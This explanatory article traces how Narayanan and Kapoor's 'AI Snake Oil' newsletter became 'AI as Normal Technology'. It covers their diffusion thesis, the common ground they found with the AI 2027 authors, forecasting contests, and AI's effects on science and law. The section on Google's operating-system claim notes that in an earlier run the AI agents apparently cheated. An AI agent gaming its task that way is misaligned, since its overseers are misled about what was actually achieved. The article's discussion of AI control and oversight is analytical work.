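# Why the AI Snake Oil newsletter became "AI as Normal Technology"

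## The renaming, its reasons and the planned book

*AI as Normal Technology* is a newsletter about how artificial intelligence affects society, written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Until 9 September 2025 they called it *AI Snake Oil*, also the title of the book they had published a year earlier. The new name comes from an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which they are expanding into a second book.

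Narayanan is a professor and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor joined the centre as a doctoral student after working at Facebook. In *About us*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the newsletter has more than 60,000 readers. When Narayanan spoke at a large machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, the speaker biography gave the figure as 75,000.

### The old project

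On 19 November 2019 Narayanan posted the slides of a talk about AI that does not do what its sellers promise. People downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and within two days Narayanan had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book. *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* explains that Narayanan did not write a book at once because he did not feel ready. In autumn 2020 Kapoor took a course on the limits of prediction that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matt Salganik. Nearly every attempt to forecast social outcomes that they studied had run into hard limits. The exception was a series of papers reporting that AI predicted civil wars far better than older statistics did, so Kapoor and Narayanan rechecked those papers. Every paper that reported the advantage contained errors, and after correction the AI models did no better than twenty-year-old methods.

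Narayanan and Kapoor started the newsletter in 2022 to develop their book *AI Snake Oil* in public, and Princeton University Press published it on 24 September 2024. In *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* (2024), they define "AI snake oil" as applications that do not work and perhaps cannot.

A typical post from November 2022, *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2022), describes an AI tool that Toronto had begun using to predict when the water at a public beach was safe for swimming. The developer claimed accuracy above 90 per cent, but the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. (A tool can fail like this and still score well overall if unsafe days are rare.) The old method, testing the water for bacteria every day, had been more accurate, and city officials never checked how the tool performed over the summer.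 When questioned, they replied that a human always made the final decision, but did not say how often the human had overruled the tool. The post treats that reply as a standard tactic, in which vendors promise full automation and then point to the fine print about human oversight when the product fails.

The label "AI snake oil" never covered all of AI. In *A sneak peek into the book*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) compared DALL-E 2, which makes images from a line of text, with COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. They called DALL-E 2's progress stunning, while COMPAS did no better than a rule based on age and number of prior offences. They argued that "AI" is an umbrella term and that much of the confusion comes from talking about everything under it at once.

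### The April 2025 essay

The term "snake oil" concerned whether a given AI product works. The essay is about what happens to a society when AI does work and keeps improving, a debate that uses several specialized terms. A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, as electricity and the internet did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, or across most economically valuable work. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly everything. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI doing the research that produces its own more capable successors, and many forecasts of a sudden leap to superintelligence depend on it.

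Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet. They expect it to change a great deal, but over decades, because people, firms and laws have to change before a new capability has much effect, and they change slowly. They intend this view as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think this control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They contrast their view with what they call the superintelligence worldview, in which AI soon becomes an agent that decides its own future and humanity's.

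### What the authors announced

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay two weeks after *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The timing was a coincidence, since the date depended on an institute symposium, but it made it easy for journalists to contrast the two. *Prospect* magazine called the essay "important, if much less hyped" than the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors. *The New Yorker* contrasted the two texts, *The Economist* ran an article on the thesis, and three opinion pieces in *The New York Times* discussed it at length within one month.

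Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say they made the change because of this reception. The essay had more influence than anything either of them had done before, which surprised them, and they took it as a signal to spend more of their time on the "medium-term future of AI". They write that the old newsletter was about "present-day and near-term impacts".

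The reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for the renaming in September 2025 concerns the time horizon. The change is also partly a move from debunking hype to building a positive worldview. They call the essay a "worldview", and on the newsletter's "At a glance" page, an annotated index of their main essays, they say the old project was about calling out dubious and harmful applications, while the new one is "more forward looking". But they did not say that they had finished with debunking, and the announcement includes a long attack on a popular chart of ChatGPT's early growth.

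The newsletter's name, web address and main subject changed, but the first book kept its title. Narayanan and Kapoor had by then written a new preface and epilogue for the paperback. They added a note to the book's page saying that the new project "picks up where AI Snake Oil left off".

The index page suggests that the overlap was even greater. It lists eight essays as "foundational" to the normal technology framework, and five of them are older than the new name. Three were published between February and July 2024, before the April essay and before the first book went on sale. They cover openly released AI models, the idea that safety is a property of a model, and numerical estimates of the risk of extinction. But a November 2024 essay on a British liver-transplant algorithm is listed under the *AI Snake Oil* heading. So for much of 2024 the two were writing both kinds of essay under the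 old name.

The authors did that sorting themselves, after the fact, so hindsight may have influenced it. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, offers outside support for it, finding two of the later arguments in "inchoate form" in the first book's chapter on existential risk. One is the distinction between inventing a technology and getting people to use it.

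The newsletter also kept checking companies' claims. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Within days, Rabanser, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2026) examined the company's write-up in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* They found that the single prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google did not define what counted as human intervention, though it described machinery for restarting stuck agents and an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat. It reported no check on whether the agents had copied existing code, even though toy operating systems are a common undergraduate project and easy to find online. Google also did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company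 could test the claim.

Readers of the old newsletter would have recognised the method, but the verdict is milder. The Toronto post ended by advising readers to treat any risk-assessment tool as suspect until its vendor proves otherwise. Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for publishing the exact cost and the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), and they accept the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They ask for independent evaluation of such experiments, which they think are too useful to dismiss as publicity.

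### The second book

Narayanan and Kapoor have planned a book since the essay first appeared. On 15 April 2025, on a site that still had the old name, they described the essay as "a new paper that we will expand into our next book". In his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan also referred to "a paper and book project". In the September announcement, they said they planned to finish the book in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

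Little about the book has been published since. On the "At a glance" page, which lists essays up to August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still say they are expanding the essay into their next book, but they give no title or publisher. Narayanan's conference biography of July 2026 lists *AI Snake Oil* and two textbooks but no forthcoming book. By the authors' schedule, the manuscript is due about now, and neither page mentions a delay.

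### STABL

On 10 November 2026 the two announced that they are founding a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), which had not been part of the previous year's plan. They are founding it with Rishi Bommasani, who had worked with them on the 2024 essay about open models and on the Google post. A bottleneck, in their usage, is a step outside the AI system, such as a clinical trial or a legal rule, that limits how fast a capability turns into results. STABL has its own newsletter, separate from *AI as Normal Technology*.

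Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will.
- Institutions are a source of stability in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform to go on serving their purpose.
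- Society needs many kinds of defence against AI risks. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one of them. Resilience, which means strengthening defences and recovery across society, is the most neglected and should become central.

The word "normal" appears in none of the four, although the second is the essay's main argument in brief.

The founders also draw their position as a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. At the top left are people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing down AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. At the bottom right are people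 who treat existing professions, procedures and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. STABL puts itself at the top right, in the "missing quadrant" of the title, but acknowledges that others are there too.

Medicine is their worked example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery, and the conversation usually stops there. Kapoor and colleagues want to go on to ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by running more of it in computer simulation or by rethinking how regulators work.

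Charts like this tend to favour the views of whoever draws them, and this one's horizontal axis also treats bottlenecks as one thing, though obstacles that slow a hospital may not slow a criminal. Kapoor and Narayanan had made that point themselves in May 2026, writing that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. The chart has no obvious place for someone who expects the economic benefits to come slowly but fears misuse soon, and wants to hold back capabilities for that reason.

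### Is "normal" the right word?

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left "a" out of the title because their view isn't limited to one kind of AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. It covers everything called AI, and similar technologies that don't go by that name. They use "normal" to advise treating AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

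They write that the title would ideally have been just "AI as Technology". They kept "normal" because the shorter version would not have made clear that they were offering an alternative to the view of AI as an exception to everything that came before. The word led to a good deal of misreading, which much of the September guide tries to correct. In one section heading, they insist that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Later they tell readers, "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics."

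Audrey Watters, who writes the newsletter *Second Breakfast*, raised a different difficulty in a talk on AI in education on 23 November 2026. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, recalls that the first book defined snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", and asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". One possible answer is that AI now works as advertised, which Watters flatly denies. Another is that people have grown so used to the deception that it seems normal. Watters's larger complaint is that the word "normal" places AI in a story where technology always moves towards progress. Drawing on the historian David Noble, who traced the corporate and military interests behind automation in post-war America, Watters argues that such stories hide who has the power to direct technology.

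The authors' texts suggest that the name changed because the subject did. "Snake oil" was a verdict on particular products, as Watters partly concedes with the aside "Hashtag not all AI", while "normal technology" is a claim about how a society absorbs the whole field, including the products that don't work. Both can be true, just as companies sold plenty of quack electric belts during electrification. The authors don't consider the outcome inevitable. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic dictates its social effects, and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction.

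Narayanan and Kapoor say less about power. In the guide they credit "individuals, organizations, institutions, policymakers" with the means to shape AI's effects, but don't ask which of these have the most power to do so. They agree with AI's boosters that the technology "is not going away". In the STABL announcement they warn that preserving the status quo for its own sake gets in the way of "technology-enabled societal progress", which is very nearly the story Watters objects to. Their position here has changed, because when they introduced the first book project, they closed by urging citizens to protest against opaque algorithmic decisions and engineers to refuse to build snake oil. Watters is asking for that kind of refusal, but neither the guide nor the four theses make a similar appeal.

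The word "normal" also looks wrong from the opposite side, if AI gradually takes over large parts of most occupations and executives come to leave many of their big decisions to it. The internet would then be a weak comparison. Even the Industrial Revolution would fall short, because machines took over mostly physical work and people could move into mental work. If machines take over mental work as well, it is hard to see what work people would move into next.

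Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute the scale of AI's effects. They describe their expectations for its effect on labour as towards the aggressive end of what economists predict, and the newsletter's tagline is now "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that the jobs of the future will be radically different, and ended with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". He also said that the framework holds unless some break, such as recursive self-improvement, occurs. On their account, "normal" describes how change comes about, through products, habits and institutions that people can influence, and leaves open how large the change will be. This position is consistent, but it defends the thesis better than it defends the title, because a reader who sees only the title cannot know that "normal"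 has a special sense.

The title also keeps leading people to classify AI in a way that Kapoor and Narayanan reject. In a 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but argued that AI is "abnormal" in its risks, because new dangers emerge that even its developers do not know about. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that May, using the word "abnormal", in quotation marks, to describe nuclear weapons.

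## What the companion guide argues

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor correct misreadings of the word "normal", restate their thesis, answer a critic, and dispute the common belief that people are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. All of this depends on a model of how a technology comes to matter, which they adapted from the standard social-science theory of how innovations spread.

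### Four stages from capability to impact

In his World Bank slides, Narayanan divides the path from capability to impact into four stages, with an example and a kind of evidence for each:

| Stage | Example | Where progress shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmark scores |
| Products | A code editor with AI inside | Studies of how much the product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
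| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics |

The first stage slows when researchers herd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones, as they neglected neural networks for decades. In the April essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

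At the product stage, the main obstacle is reliability. A model that usually gets a task right can still make a poor product, because customers may need it to be right nearly every time. Self-driving cars are the essay's example. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. The cars needed more than two decades because their mistakes could kill people, so developers could not speed up the loop.

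Early adoption takes time because people have to learn what a tool is good for and, in risky work, whether it is safe. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms.

Adaptation means changing organisations, laws and habits to suit the technology. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a big electric motor, kept the shafts, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the flow of work, and changed how they trained and organised their workers. The transition took about 40 years. Better motors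 would probably not have shortened it much, because electric motors worked well long before it was complete.

Some organisations hardly adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay in upgrading it.

The analogy with electricity is weak in one respect, because AI can give advice on its own adoption, whereas a motor could not advise a factory owner on how to rearrange the floor. Critics have pressed this point. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) raised a different doubt, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. This doubt is less serious, and Narayanan and Kapoor can easily accept it, since they expect AI's social effects to be unpredictable.

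### A "very weak claim"

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a thesis from the four stages and restate it in the guide. They argue that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI, meaning when a capability reaches users in a product, and not when a lab develops it. Product designers, employers, professional bodies, regulators and users all come between the lab and the final effect. Each can change the outcome, so society can worry less about the speed of research and work more on deployment. They extend this argument to AI that improves its own design, because many of the limits on what it can do lie outside the system.

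They call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological. They are not predicting any particular effect, and they count anyone who shares this picture of cause and effect as a supporter. They think it needs stating only because it contradicts the superintelligence worldview, which seems just as obvious to the people who hold it.

The claim is only partly as modest as it sounds. It is close to a truism that a model nobody uses has no effect on society. But the policy advice also depends on the people along the chain having enough time to act, which is a substantial forecast. It also requires "deployment" to include a lab's use of its own models, which may begin before any product exists. Narayanan and Kapoor warn elsewhere in the guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which is an odd warning to need for a weak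 claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor also split the argument into an economic half and a safety half. The economic half is that greater capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion, the slow process by which people and organisations take up a technology and change how they work. The safety half is that people can control AI systems even without solving alignment, and that this control does not look especially hard to achieve and needs no scientific breakthrough. A hospital manager might accept the first half from experience and have no opinion on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that position coherent, and they report that the economic half has resonated most, particularly with people in charge of AI strategy in various industries.

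Both halves rest on the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Someone who rejects that premise has reason to doubt both.

### Deployment and diffusion

A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor object when commentators call this rapid diffusion. They want to know how many people use the capability, for how long and for what.

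Their most striking figure concerns "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after these became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. The authors, keen users themselves, found the number depressing. It supports their distinction, but they also report that the use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a feature that chose the model automatically. This shows that users' habits can change quickly, rather than over years, when the product improves.

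The guide's second case is medicine. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors used AI, but that total included software for transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

The companion guide also criticizes a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix. It argues that the comparison is misleading because social networks are of little use until people's friends join, and Netflix charged for a subscription. The chart also stops at two months, so it doesn't show that growth then slowed. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users.

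Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI seems to be arriving faster than earlier technologies did. They used to attribute this feeling to a cognitive bias, but now think they were wrong. In the 1990s, people came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and they tried it at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities reach everyone immediately, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

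The World Bank slides turn use into an estimate of economic effect. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Narayanan sets beside this a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second range by the first gives the assumed saving, a quarter of the time:

- low end: 0.5% of hours × 0.25 saved = 0.125%
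- high end: 3.5% of hours × 0.25 saved = 0.875%

The ratio is the same at both ends of the range because the calculation assumes throughout that AI saves a quarter of the time. The result depends on that assumption as much as on the hours. If AI saved half the time, the gains would double. The calculation also counts only time saved on existing work, and leaves out anything people would not have done without AI.

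The data on hours is more than two years old, the doctors' answers date from 2023 and 2024, and the ChatGPT figure predates GPT-5. These figures describe how adoption began and can't establish how much people use AI in December 2026. The formula is still useful with newer numbers. At the same saving, people would have to use AI in 20 per cent of all work hours for a productivity gain of five percentage points.

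### The dispute with the authors of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, progress accelerates sharply once AI systems take over AI research. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, responded to the April essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and remove most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But several of his objections apply even without the loop.

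Alexander thinks the essay's account of diffusion focuses on the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold long meetings, make an official decision, pay millions of dollars and train its doctors, but doctors simply started using ChatGPT, mostly without going through their institutions. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's figure of 12 per cent. The two surveys must differ in whom they asked or what they counted as use, and each side has quoted the figure that supports its argument.

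Alexander also doubts that hours of use measure importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. In his scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI labs, governments and armed forces. The labs face little regulation and know their own tools well, so the usual barriers to adoption hardly apply. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to cut red tape elsewhere.

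Alexander next disputes the claim that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. He notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If self-driving software took decades, he argues, that was probably because it learned too little from each example, and future systems may learn more efficiently. This is a good reason not to assume that other AI will develop as slowly as self-driving cars did. It is a weaker objection to the argument that safety testing slows AI down, because a regulator may demand evidence from many miles of driving however quickly the car learned.

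In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander mostly talks past them, and they decline to answer him point by point. They say AI self-improvement is central to his argument but not to theirs, because they think better technical design cannot remove outside bottlenecks. They also say he treats human ability as a biological quantity, whereas they think it comes largely from tools, including AI.

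The second complaint is only partly fair. Alexander does write about evolution on the African savanna, but he also describes how better methods and software kept raising the best human performance, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own view. They postpone a full answer on diffusion to a later essay and do not address his point about adoption inside the labs. They also had not dealt with military AI, which the original essay explicitly left out.

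In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. On 12 November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement promised in the guide. In it, Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others agreed on eleven points.

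The first two matter most. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, by which they mean systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. Both also accept that strong AGI, if somebody builds and deploys it within a decade, would not be normal at all. They further agreed that:

- AI will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, yet at the end of 2029 it may still fail at booking a flight;
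- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and its spread through the economy is generally good;
- alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep AI out of autonomous control of critical systems;
- developers owe the public transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and governments need the expertise to follow the industry;
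- a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The two sides still have large disagreements about how capable AI can become, and about whether automated AI research would set off an explosion of capabilities or run into outside bottlenecks. *AI 2027* also expects that unless somebody solves alignment, other means of control will fail on strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in those means. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, later than their April estimates. Alexander had complained that Narayanan and Kapoor would not commit to a timeline. In the guide they came closer to one, saying they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

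Both camps underestimated AI, and one expectation they shared has already failed. The signatories thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By August 2026, language models were solving important open problems in mathematics, as the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) mentions in passing in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

### Forecasting and persuasion

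The April essay makes one prediction that outsiders can check by comparing forecasting scores. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans who work in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

Their reason is that forecasting differs from chess, where computing power alone gives machines a decisive advantage. Much of the error in a forecast comes from chance in the events themselves, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. They think good human teams are already near that limit. Alexander agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. He points out that someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits.

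The evidence changed quickly in 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern novel, one-off events. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolated from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a fixed set of past human forecasts.

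Live contests avoid that problem. In the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal cup, people and bots compete on about fifty questions. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won it, the first to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Luck matters a good deal over fifty questions, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

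*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which is the closest match to the prediction's wording. The bots trailed by 20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in the summer, a gap that chance could easily produce. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot.

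The forecasting prediction narrowly stands, because AI has caught up with trained humans but has not clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about something many people doubted if the scores now level off, but further gains would show that humans were not already near the limit. Alexander had found no decisive refutation of the prediction, and expected in July to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts still think AI trails superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy.

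The test also needs a fixed rule about which tools the human team may use. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI will improve human forecasters too, and the best ones already use it for research. But a frontier model is hardly a "simple" tool, and if the human team may use one, a win for the humans is little evidence of AI's limits.

Comparing forecasts only on accuracy also ignores cost. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, while a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Even if the two were equally accurate, the lower price would let more people afford a good forecast.

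None of these contests measures persuasion, so the second half of the prediction needs separate evidence. That evidence will be harder to get, because researchers running a direct experiment would have to try to talk people into harming their own interests.

### What would count against the thesis

Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told people newly sympathetic to the essay that they may have misunderstood it. Its thesis is that AI's effects will come slowly even if capabilities advance fast, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence either way. This invites the objection that no evidence could count against the thesis.

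Kapoor and Narayanan's position is a reasonable response to that moment, because a theory about diffusion should be judged by evidence about diffusion, and one product launch provides very little. They also wrote in the essay that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology.

A more serious difficulty is that, according to the joint statement, both camps expect AI to look normal until strong AGI arrives. Slow adoption in 2026 therefore fits either view, and surveys of doctors or office workers cannot yet show which is right. Part of the thesis is also advice about how to treat AI, which can be good or bad but cannot be proved wrong by events as a forecast can.

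The forecasting part can fail, and several observations would count against it:

- Somebody builds strong AGI and deploys it by about 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed in writing that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.
- Productivity across the economy jumps within a year or two of a new capability, before firms have reorganised around it.
- Hospitals, courts or banks routinely hand consequential decisions to new models within months of release. The essay predicts that diffusion in such work will stay slow.
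- AI beats well-equipped teams of trained forecasters by a clear margin, season after season.
- A model causes great harm from inside a lab, before its developer has offered it to anyone. The many points of control after release would then have come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that reports when agents have become capable enough to transform a given field. They regard reaching that threshold as necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient, so what happens afterward is the most informative. Rapid change within months would mean the barriers to change were weaker than they thought, while years of little change despite capable agents would mean the barriers are real.

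## Essays on science, law and software work

Narayanan and Kapoor have applied their argument to science, law and software. In each case they point to a step that AI makes much faster and a slower step that still depends on people. The claims in these essays are easier to check than the general thesis, because other researchers count papers, lawsuits and jobs.

### Science

AI company leaders expect the technology to speed up research enormously. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that AI might slow research instead.

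They begin with what they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists' yearly output of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress stayed constant or slowed. Nobody can measure progress directly, so they rely on five indirect measures:

- A paper counts as "disruptive" if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The share of such papers has fallen.
- The number of different phrases in paper titles, a rough sign of new ideas, grew until the early 2000s and then stagnated.
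- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people and money were at work.
- In 1970, 90 per cent of prizewinning discoveries were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the figure was 50 per cent.
- Computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy have improved at a steady or falling rate while the number of researchers has multiplied.

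Together, these measures are good evidence that science makes less progress per researcher than it used to. They are weaker evidence that science as a whole has slowed, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. In a reply to a reader of AI as Normal Technology, they also called the finding on disruptive papers preliminary. All five measures describe science before chatbots, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will widen the gap depends on the reasons they give.

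AI speeds up reading, coding, analysis and writing, but it does not increase the attention scientists can give each other's papers. The essay repeats Chu and Evans's finding that new ideas have a harder time getting noticed when very many papers are published. Checking papers is also slow. Peer reviewers rarely look at code, and errors in the use of older machine-learning methods had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), by July 2026 the need for people to check AI-generated papers was making journals slower and more expensive.

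Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scientists could hold on to bad theories because the theories predict well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' motions well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits. Similarly, an AI model that researchers trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well without finding the law of gravity.

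The best data so far on AI's effects comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), in which Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers. Scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*. But research that uses AI covers a narrower set of questions. This fits the paradox, though Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* cautions that these are correlations. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI.

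Mathematics has since become the strongest evidence against the essay. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, though in August Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* still rated AI models as nowhere near experienced academic mathematicians. Anthropic published two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, in July, and OpenAI published ten new mathematical results from its latest model in August. A Quanta Magazine journalist who had expected AI to find only niche uses in mathematics wrote that the scale of the change became clearer over that summer.

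The geometry result settled a question that mathematicians had cared about for decades, so it did more than add to the number of papers. In mathematics, one early objection to the essay has held up well. When the essay appeared, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said it described AI that was much like the language models of July 2025, while company leaders were talking about very different future systems.

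Narayanan and Kapoor gave an answer before these results arrived. They borrow it from the mathematician William Thurston, who held that mathematics exists to give people understanding and that theorems are only a means to it. As a young man, Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the field. Much remained to be discovered, but the famous results had already been proved and Thurston's write-ups were hard to follow. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, also treats understanding as the ultimate goal of mathematics.

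It is too early to judge AI's results by that standard, because it will take years to find out whether students desert the affected fields. But if progress means settling important questions, AI is already speeding up mathematics. Other sciences may not follow, because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug has to go through trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor want funders to study what slows science down, universities to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, and developers to build tools that find errors. They write that companies that only help scientists produce more are adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

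### Law

AI speeds up legal research, drafting and document review. But clients pay for an outcome, such as a good settlement, and that often depends on whether their lawyers do better than the other side's. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that if both sides can produce more for the same money, both will, and the outcome may cost as much as before.

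Their main example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each party must hand over relevant documents. A party can request far too many documents, forcing its opponent to search for and review them all. The opponent can respond by handing over so many that the useful ones are hard to find. Either tactic puts pressure on the other side to settle. Digital search should have made discovery cheaper, but the number of digital documents grew enormously at the same time. In their costlier cases, the 200 largest American companies spent an average of $66 million each on litigation in 2000 and $115 million in 2008.

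Those figures are old, come from the companies themselves and cover only expensive disputes. Curl and colleagues concede that such data can't show what digitisation caused. The mechanism is still plausible, and they find a similar pattern in contracts. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, though some scholars think the extra pages deal with real risks.

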